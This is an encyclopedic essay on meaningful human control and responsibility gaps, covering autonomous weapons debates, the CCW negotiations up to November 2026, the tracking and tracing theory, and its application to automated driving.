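# Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

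## Responsibility gaps and the demand for human control over weapons

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that leaves some human morally responsible for what the system does. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy and law, coined the phrase in 2013 in an argument about armed robots. Diplomats took it up in Geneva, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of it with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Meeting both conditions may not be enough to keep a system's outcomes within anyone's control, which matters because many philosophers hold that people deserve moral judgement only for what they control.

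The demand for human control over weapons responds to a worry about blame. People usually count as responsible for a harm when they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and had some control over it. A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system causes harm and no one meets these conditions. Even an investigator who knew every fact would find nobody to blame, whereas in an unsolved crime a guilty person exists but the police have failed to find them.

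### A strike on a school bus

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats, describes sensor-fused munitions, which are already in service. A commander picks an area and fires the munition over it. Its sensors search for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it homes in on the first match and explodes. After launch, the commander cannot control what it hits. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. Suppose the munition hits a bus full of children.

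With the weapon as it exists, the engineers or the commander could be blamed. The engineers wrote the profile, and an inquiry can ask them why a bus fits it. The commander chose a limited area and a short period, and should have known whether a road with civilian traffic ran through the area. A hypothetical version of the weapon would recognise targets with a neural network trained on thousands of images, and would search a whole district for hours.

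Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explained why it is then hard to hold the engineers responsible. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rule that failed, and a reader can find it in the code. A learning machine forms its rules from examples, and some machines keep changing them in use. The engineers chose the method and the data, but they could not have foreseen that the machine would mistake this bus, at this angle and in this light, for an armoured vehicle. Matthias reasoned that if people are responsible only for what they can foresee and influence, the makers and operators of such machines are often not responsible for what the machines do. Society must then either give up the machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

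Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the problem to war. His example was an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are plainly surrendering, and his reasoning also applies to the bus. The programmers can reply that they warned the army about mistaken targets, so the army accepted the risk when it deployed the weapon. The commander ordered a search for military vehicles and did not choose the bus. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for a choice that the officer's order did not determine, although armies already hold officers responsible when a shell strays and could extend the practice to autonomous weapons. Nobody can punish the machine either, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

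His argument is weakest on the commander. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets is recklessly risking other people's lives, which is an ordinary ground for blame. But this reply works only where the danger was plain. If the weapon had passed years of tests, the officer had read the reports, and the attack on the bus was a very rare failure, then the officer took reasonable care and the children still died. A sceptic may call that an accident, like the collapse of a soundly built bridge. The comparison is not quite right, because a bridge that falls has stopped working, whereas the weapon selected a target and attacked it, which is its purpose.

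Blame is also only one of the things that can go missing. An army could compensate the families without finding anyone at fault, and the families might still want to know why it happened. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated four kinds of gap:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to those affected why the system acted as it did.
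- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot give citizens an account of what a public body did by means of the system.
- In an active responsibility gap, designers and users do not know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the means or the will to meet them.

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mostly about culpability. The campaigners who brought the subject to governments also wanted accountability, and they wanted people to take on duties before a weapon was fired.

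### Article 36 and the British doctrine

The phrase "meaningful human control" originated in a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April under the same title as Sparrow's article, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, with no higher human authority. It considered this "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system correctly assessed the principles of the law of war.

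The ministry did expect trouble with two of those principles. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ministry treated both as hard problems for a machine to solve, probably with some form of artificial intelligence. Article 36 objected that the rules have no technical solution, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. It argued that a person has to make that moral judgement, and that the law draws its force from people who could break the rules but choose to follow them.

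The minister's promise was also too easy to keep, because somebody sets the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a government could always point to some human control. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control and named three requirements, without claiming that they were complete. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

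Information and action correspond closely to knowledge and control, the two things Matthias found missing. Accountability cannot replace them. An army can announce that the commander is responsible for whatever happens to the bus, but if the commander could neither foresee nor prevent the strike, holding the commander responsible would be unfair in the way Sparrow described.

Article 36 also insisted that control must cover each individual attack. One attack may include several target objects, but the organisation argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require fresh consideration of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The altered weapon in the bus case fails this requirement because its commander gave one order in the morning and the weapon did not encounter the bus until the afternoon.

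### Control over what?

In November 2013, Article 36 took the phrase "meaningful human control" to Geneva in a memo for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Article 36 warned that having a person "in the loop" proves little, since that person might press a fire button whenever a light comes on and know nothing else. It also asked how far programming could count as a form of human control. It put more trust in limits on space and time, because if the search area is small and fixed and the period is short, a commander can find out which civilian objects lie inside the area, weigh the risk and call off the attack.

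At a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept of meaningful human control. By then speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2014) printed the phrase with a blank after "over" and listed candidates to fill it: weapon systems, their critical functions (finding, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or individual attacks. The choice matters because an army that tests a weapon thoroughly and can recall it at any time can fairly claim to control the weapon system, even if no one ever considered the attack on the bus.

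The other terms were no better defined. UNIDIR observed that some people take control to mean that an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision, while others think careful design and reliable performance are enough, even if nobody decides on each target. The institute also distinguished the predictability of a weapon's action from the predictability of its result in a particular place, which are easily confused. A munition that always strikes the hottest engine in its area acts predictably, but it will hit a bus that nobody expected on that road if the bus has the hottest engine.

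UNIDIR doubted that states needed an exact definition of meaningful human control. The law of war forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. That precedent supports UNIDIR's view only if states later establish the term's meaning through practice, and in 2014 they had little practice to draw on because the weapons hardly existed.

In April 2016 Article 36 offered more detail in a background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. It proposed four elements:

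- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information for users about the result they want, the weapon itself and the surroundings in which it will operate;
- a human decision to activate the weapon, made while the information is still fresh, with some means of stepping in afterwards;
- accountability, which should reach past the commander to the wider system that makes and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

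Each element can be met to a greater or lesser degree. If the surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer operation means less control. The organisation did not say how much control would be enough.

The paper also gives a legal argument for the words that others had dropped. The law of war places duties on people, who must assess each attack in the circumstances of the time. On this view, machines run a process whose results a commander has to anticipate; they do not apply the law themselves. If autonomous weapons lead armies to count a whole day's operation across a district as one "attack", a single assessment at the start would satisfy the letter of the rule but protect civilians much less.

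### The American wording

In November 2012, before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR cited the directive as a version of the view that good design can secure human control, and called judgment a more passive notion than control.

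The American wording requires human judgment over the use of force, and a person can finish judging before launch. A commander who studies the district, reads the test reports and decides that a search of several hours is acceptable has exercised that judgment, even with no say in which vehicles the weapon then attacks. The same launch fails Article 36's standard, because no one assessed the later attacks one by one. The two standards also assign responsibility differently. If the weapon attacks a bus, the commander answers under the American wording for the decision to launch, and the attack counts only as a risk that the commander accepted or overlooked. Article 36 wanted somebody to answer for the attack itself.

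The choice of adjective matters less than what control must contain. Article 36 conceded in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" would all leave that question open. It preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" ties the standard to context. Armed forces find "appropriate" attractive for the same reason, since the appropriate level of control may be low in some contexts.

There is a practical case for the looser standard. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and fighting between machines may become too fast for people to follow. UNIDIR raised both difficulties without resolving them. It also reported the weapons analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one minimum standard of meaningful control proposed in 2014. A definition strict enough to exclude the altered munition might therefore also exclude weapons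 that few people want to ban.

### The Geneva talks to November 2026

The two vocabularies were combined in the drafts of a group of government experts under the CCW. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The phrase used a noun from each side and an adjective close to the American one. In the December 2025 version, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts kept "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but as something that states should ensure. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asks for the lack of such control to be an explicit ground for prohibition. The organisation would accept either phrase, provided the ban was clear. In March 2026 the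 campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), kept the original term, meaningful human control, and the original argument that responsibility and accountability are impossible without it.

By the summer the draft was more specific. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) commented on two of its paragraphs. One required human judgement and control and listed measures to secure them, and the other required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Much of this closely resembled the elements that Article 36 set out in 2016.

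The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, their chairman told a later UN meeting. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua what the *Washington Post* had learned from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to this account, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards in a closed session on the last day, including requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably and that a human review the targets an AI system has identified before a strike. The American standard is also being revised. President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026, but Tan reported that the government had published no new version by late September.

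The references to control stayed in the text, but the word order changed. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording, "human judgement and control", in which "human" describes both nouns. The new wording, "control and human judgment", could be read to include control by software. Greece accepted it because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another UN transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

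The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed that states start negotiating rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties could block the proposal. Løvold (2026) described the final night from the supporters' side in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

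In the end, states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed the change of verb to reporters, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story. States did not commit to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They also left open which weapons the instrument would forbid and which it would only regulate. The September report is the nearest thing they have to an agreed draft. The wording that delegates quoted from it includes control and human judgment but not the word "meaningful".

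Thirteen years of talks have produced wording that Greece and Türkiye could both accept while expecting different things from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a similar problem in 2018 in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" had won wide support, but nobody had a theory detailed enough to tell a lawmaker or an engineer what would satisfy it. A government could endorse the phrase and mean control by a soldier who approves every target, or by programmers who finished their work years before the war.

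## The two conditions: tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its theory from the debate about free will, in which philosophers ask what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions. Incompatibilists think people can be responsible only for choices that don't result from ordinary causes such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even for actions with such causes, provided they can recognise reasons and act on them.

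On the compatibilist view, responsibility depends on how well a process responds to reasons, so a process that includes a machine could still qualify. If responsibility instead depended on a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might always destroy responsibility for it.

### Guidance control

The 2018 theory adapts the version of compatibilism that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first printed in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) called the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it, such as deliberation or habit, is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

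An agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He could help at no serious risk and accepts that he ought to, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The process that governs his behaviour does not respond to a strong reason that he recognises, so he is not responsible in the way an indifferent neighbour would be. To test whether a process responds to reasons, one asks what it would lead the person to do if the reasons were different, even if the person could not have brought those circumstances about.

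For Fischer and Ravizza, a "moderately" responsive mechanism must recognise reasons regularly but need only sometimes act on them, which is why weak-willed people remain responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a stricter requirement, that the mechanism recognise strong reasons and act on them across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. The stricter version suits machines better, because the weaker one would allow a weapon that always recognised civilians but only occasionally held its fire.

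A mechanism is a person's own when they have taken responsibility for it. To do this, they must see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random, so they cannot blame the coin afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but the mechanism is not their own because somebody else installed it.

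Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, drawing on philosophers who hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. On their view, when a commander launches a weapon that searches for its own targets, the mechanism behind the attack is a socio-technical system that includes the commander's deliberation, the sensors, the software, the staff, the training and the rules for using the weapon.

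The rest of the theory depends on this step. Once the machine counts as part of the mechanism, its behaviour must respond to reasons too, so a thoughtful commander is not enough. Yet the step is introduced with an "if" and supported by little argument. A critic could accept that a notebook extends its owner's memory and still deny that a weapon launched in the morning is carrying out the commander's own decision that afternoon.

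### Tracking

The tracking condition adapts the demand for responsiveness to reasons. Its name comes from Robert Nozick, who used the idea of tracking in 1981 to explain knowledge. Suppose Federer is beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final when a viewer goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer returns, sees a match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is the champion. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

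The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Nozick's four conditions for knowledge. The claim must be true, the person must believe it, and two subjunctive conditionals must hold, which are statements about what would happen if things were different:

- If the claim were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the two conditionals to a military system that reports whether children are at a target. The system would report no children if there were none, and would report children if there were any. The ordinary "if" of logic would be too weak here, because it makes a statement true whenever its first half is false. When no children are at the target, it would make "if there are children, the system reports them" true even of a system with a broken camera.

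The system needs to pass both tests. If its camera is dead, it never reports children, so it passes the first test but fails the second. An alarm that always reports children fails the first test and passes the second, and its operators would soon learn to ignore it.

A system can also give right answers for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns from photographs to tell wolves from huskies and then sorts new pictures correctly. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program learned to detect snow. It would label a husky in the snow a "wolf". Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the fault, so a tester has to change the background and keep the animal the same.

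The sensor-fused munition has a similar fault. In an area that holds only combat vehicles, it will hit combat vehicles every time, but it does not track them, because it would respond the same way to a school bus.

The tracking condition requires a system to detect the relevant facts accurately and respond to the reasons those facts give people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate people from the final effect, and required that this responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable. A weapon that detected every child and attacked anyway would fail the condition because it ignored people's reasons not to attack. A weapon that held its fire whenever it registered a child, but often mistook children for adults, would fail because its detection was unreliable.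 If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour has to change with them.

The machine needs to behave as the relevant human reasons require, but it does not need to understand morality, and the people around it can supply part of what it lacks. The authors gave the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but the same gauge does not track it for a new crew that nobody has told.

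The two conditionals, if read strictly, would rule out every system based on machine learning, because all such systems sometimes make mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore allowed a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the system's purpose. For example, a care robot should respond to signs of distress more reliably than a shop robot. They gave no figure for any purpose, including weapons. Allowing some errors is hard to avoid, because human soldiers make mistakes too, but it means that a weapon can satisfy the tracking condition and still, on rare occasions, kill children it failed to detect.

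The definition also requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and leaving this open causes more problems on public roads than in armies.

Even when everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, drew on Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Under the law of war, commanders face this kind of choice when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the two have no common unit. Two conscientious commanders could decide differently and both be reasonable.

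One answer is that a system tracks well enough if it takes any option the reasons permit. But Kozlovski also described the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people who face such a choice settle it by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. If Chang is right, a machine that picks one of the permitted options replaces a human commitment, even though it violates no reason anyone already had. Kozlovski presented this as an unsolved problem for the theory.

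### Tracing

A system might respond well to human reasons even though nobody understood it or felt answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compared such a system to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not their own. The tracing condition is meant to exclude such cases. It adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism that produces an action be the agent's own.

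Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. The driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink, which the driver made while sober and knowing that a drive would follow. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

The drunk driver is one person acting at two different times, whereas an autonomous system involves many people and a machine that carries out part of the action. An example that bridges this difference is the collision-avoidance system on an airliner, which steers the plane away from nearby aircraft and coordinates with their systems. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. They can override it, and there are rules for when they should, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding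 theirs.

A pilot who may have to override the system should check before the flight whether the cockpit allows it. If the pilot neglects this check and later cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that neglect. But even a careful pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did everything properly and one of them did not, responsibility may trace back to that person. The authors also concluded that designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

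From these cases they derived the condition itself. At least one human involved in the system's design or use must have two kinds of understanding:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them, or react morally in other ways, because of those effects and their own role.

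Tracing requires the same person to know the weapon's faults and accept responsibility for its use. An engineer who knows the faults but regards the weapon's use as someone else's business has little motive to prevent an accident, while an officer who accepts responsibility but has never heard of the faults does not know what to prevent. Tracing is therefore supposed to ensure that someone is able and willing to act before an accident, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

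The paper's abstract gives a weaker version of the tracing condition, which requires only that the design make it possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A signed launch order would satisfy this version for almost any weapon, even if the officer who signed it didn't know how the weapon worked. Only the fuller version addresses the worry about blame, because it concerns what the officer knows.

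How much the person must understand remains unclear. Kozlovski asked whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or whether the person needs expert knowledge of its inner workings, and noted that the theory leaves this vague so that it can fit different settings. In Kozlovski's example, adapted from other philosophers, a manager named Herbert rejects a Black woman's job application on the recommendation of a screening program that is biased against Black women. Herbert has final authority over hiring and good reason to trust the program, which is accredited. The program gives no reasons for its recommendations, so he cannot discover the bias. Kozlovski concluded that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination and cannot explain it.

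Explainable software would help Herbert, and Kozlovski expected that explanations would often be the practical way to satisfy the tracing condition. But in later work that Kozlovski quoted, Santoni de Sio thought that explainable algorithms were neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation is of little use to someone who lacks the training to judge it or the power to act on it.

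### Two test cases

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tested their account on a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war. She uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she succeeds. They concluded that both conditions hold. The weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that she cares about, and she understands what it does and is plainly guilty. Meaningful human control can therefore coexist with a war crime, since it keeps someone responsible without making the conduct right.

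The verdict that the commander is guilty is convincing, but the claim that her weapon satisfies the tracking condition is less so. The condition concerns relevant moral reasons, and morality condemns a wish to win at the expense of civilians. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found that "reasons" in the theory could mean either the reasons that actually move people or the reasons that really count for or against an action, and argued for the second reading. On that reading, the commander's weapon fails the condition because it does not respond to the presence of civilians, which counts against the attack. Since she is still guilty, this would imply that someone can be responsible for what a system does even when it is not under meaningful human control.

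The first reading awkwardly implies that a weapon unable to recognise civilians would be out of control when used by an officer who wants to spare them, but under control when used by one who does not care. This makes some sense, since the weapon may do what the careful officer was trying to avoid. It would still be a strange rule for a treaty, because a weapons inspector cannot check the intentions of every future user.

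In the other case, nobody intends to misuse the weapon. Its programmers know its limits very well, but they do not feel responsible for how an army uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No one satisfies the tracing condition, because the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. The paper concludes that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

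"Arguably" is the right word, because the condition as they defined it also covers a person who is merely in a position to understand. The programmers could have realised that people would blame them for staying silent about a dangerous fault, and an army that trains its officers badly can also be blamed. The case is a clear gap only if the condition requires people to actually be aware of their responsibility. The authors seemed to favour this reading when they wrote that commanders who do not feel that a system's actions are their own may leave it outside meaningful human control, however strict their legal duties. The remedy is fairly simple and the same on either reading. The programmers must tell the commanders what the weapon cannot do, and the army must train the commanders until they understand it.

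### How close must the decision be?

The two conditions do not specify when a person must decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought the timing essential. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that no one may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". He thought the person must not only be present but also be accountable and have training, information and time to deliberate. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, similarly wanted a human to decide at or very near the moment of lethal impact.

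Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with such critics about the weapons of 2018. Those weapons could not apply the law's distinctions or adjust to the details of a battlefield, so one that started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control. But they rejected the general rule that someone must decide just before every attack, because people can control effects that are distant in time and space.

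That reply addresses only part of Asaro's argument. He held that the law requires a human to consider the lives at stake before ending them, and that this duty would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. He wrote that if software can distinguish civilians better than a person can, it should advise the person. A weapon that met both the tracking and tracing conditions could still kill someone whose life no human had considered, and for Asaro that would be wrong even if an officer accepted full responsibility.

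Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, took nearly the opposite view. NATO plans an attack in six phases:

1. Staff analyse the commander's goals.
2. They develop and validate the targets.
3. They compare the available weapons.
4. The commander assigns weapons to targets.
5. A unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results.

Roorda argued that the crucial human decision is the last one that can influence the violent effects. For a weapon that hunts for enemy tanks by itself, that is the decision to launch. Whoever launches it must be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful, given the weapon, the intelligence and how the situation could change. If in doubt, that person can shrink the area, shorten the mission, choose another weapon or call off the attack. The weapon need not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, because the law judges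 the results of a decision and does not prescribe a machine's abilities.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that control can be exercised in advance and that rules and institutions help create it. They objected that Roorda seemed to assume existing practices would be enough for any future weapon. They cited a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to judge before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's ability to obey the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy has tampered with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A procedure can assign these judgments to a general who is unable to make them. People who rely on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the results.

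The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Roorda granted in a footnote that commanders must know, to a reasonable standard, how a weapon would respond to different situations, and that this is harder with millions of lines of code. He expected commanders to restrict sophisticated weapons more tightly because they understood them less well. His position comes close to accepting half of the tracing condition. The two sides still disagree about whether armies that follow their present procedures will have commanders who know this much about their weapons, a factual question that neither side tested.

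Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argued that control at the planning stage does little for dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue targets that appear during the operation, and leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, even among civilians. They also argued that a single strict procedure for every autonomous weapon and use would be too restrictive. The tracking and tracing conditions also allow the requirements to vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore left open the possibility that armies could keep a highly autonomous weapon under meaningful human control if the technology and the institutions improved and commanders used it only for suitable operations.

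## Automated driving: whose reasons count and what drivers understand

An army decides in advance who may direct a weapon and whose aims it serves, but no chain of command settles this for an automated car on a public road. Its passenger wants to get home, pedestrians want to cross the street safely, legislators have set a speed limit, and engineers at a company wrote the software. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also applied their theory to automated driving and derived guidelines from the tracking and tracing conditions.

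Two of the guidelines concern tracking. The first is that automated cars should obey traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions that drivers follow. The second is that planners should redesign roads to prevent hard cases, because the system that people need to control includes the road as well as the car. Motorways already do this to some extent, since they carry few kinds of road user and leave vehicles little freedom of movement. The third guideline, which concerns tracing, is that drivers need training and a licence for their actual task, which in a partly automated car is mostly to watch a machine and correct it.

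How closely a driver must supervise depends on the car. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 (manual driving) to level 5 (full automation). Most systems on sale are at level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over on request.

It is hard to say which unwritten conventions an automated car should follow. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, considered cars that imitate human drivers so that other people can predict them. If most people speed on a certain stretch of road, these cars will speed there too, and their designers will in effect have overruled the legislators. Yet a car that never breaks a rule is not ideal either, because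 a good driver crosses a solid line to avoid a collision and can justify this to a judge afterwards. The authors doubted that cars would soon be able to tell which breaches are justified. Excessive caution is also a problem, because pedestrians who learn that automated cars always brake may start stepping out in front of them.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed a way to order the competing reasons. They studied dual-mode cars, which a person can drive by hand or leave to an automated mode such as Tesla's Autopilot. For example, such a car might steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends this because she plans to go home, and she wants to go to bed early so that she will work well the next day. All these reasons explain the same movement, but those close to it are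 called proximal and those further from it distal. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to what the car does.

The scale builds on a model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic choices such as the destination, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio added norms and values, which extends the scale to people who aren't driving. On their account, legislators who change a speed limit have some control over a car if its behaviour changes accordingly.

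One of their examples is a trip home. Lucy wants to drive for a while, so the car hands her the controls. A few minutes later its sensors detect an obstruction in the road, and Lucy is not slowing down. A car that simply left her in charge would track her proximal reason, the wish to drive, and fail to track her distal reason, which is to get home safely. In the authors' version the car takes back control and avoids the collision. It follows a rule with two steps:

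1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

The rule works for Lucy because safety is both the more distal reason and the more important one. But a more distal reason can be less important. If Lucy wants to stop for coffee and the stop would make her late to bed, a car that applied the rule literally would not stop.

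The scale also does not determine whose distal reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought that a car should respond to some of its driver's reasons and to some of other people's, as expressed in moral and legal norms. They left the question of which reasons to include to public debate, because reasonable people may disagree.

### Mistaken drivers and open choices

The scale lists intentions, plans, norms and values, but Veluwenkamp objected that none of these is strictly a reason. The distinction between reasons that move people to act and reasons that count in favour of an action matters on the road because drivers make mistakes. Suppose Lucy signals for an exit that she believes is the quickest way home, but the road beyond it is closed. A car that tracked her intention to steer right would leave the motorway, even though the closure counts against it. She could also be wrong about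 a distal plan, so both kinds of reason occur at every point on the scale.

Veluwenkamp's main argument comes from the theory of responsibility on which the tracking condition rests. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motive, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. Responding to motives is therefore not the kind of control that responsibility requires. Veluwenkamp wanted to keep the scale but have engineers fill it with facts that count for or against an action, rather than the driver's mental states.

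This change makes it harder to use tracking to decide who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had suggested that identifying the people whose reasons a car tracks helps to show who controls it. That works for intentions, because each intention belongs to a particular person. But a child in the road gives the driver, the designer and everyone else a reason to brake. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way, so tracking them does not single anyone out.

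Veluwenkamp saw three solutions. Supporters of the theory could reject those moral theories, or they could return to motives and give up the support of the philosophy of responsibility. Veluwenkamp preferred the third option, which is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Tracking would then show only that the car behaves as it should.

A car that tracked only good reasons might overrule its passengers too often. Kozlovski imagined a gambling addict who tells his car to drive to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse, as it clearly should if told to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's freedom to choose their destination is itself a reason that counts. Designers would still have to decide where that freedom ends, which they could do in advance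 by excluding the choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

Kozlovski's more general objection, that reasons often leave several actions open, applies to either reading. Suppose a car is following a slow cyclist on a narrow road. It can wait and delay the traffic behind it, or pass with a gap that is legal but unpleasant for the cyclist. Neither choice is necessarily better. Kozlovski argued that the proximity scale would require a numerical value for each reason, which assumes a common unit that may not exist.

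The criticism is partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ranked reasons by how closely they influence the car's behaviour, and reasons can be ranked without a unit of measurement. However, their rule cannot settle a conflict between two reasons that influence the behaviour equally closely, which may be the case for the cyclist's comfort and the other drivers' time.

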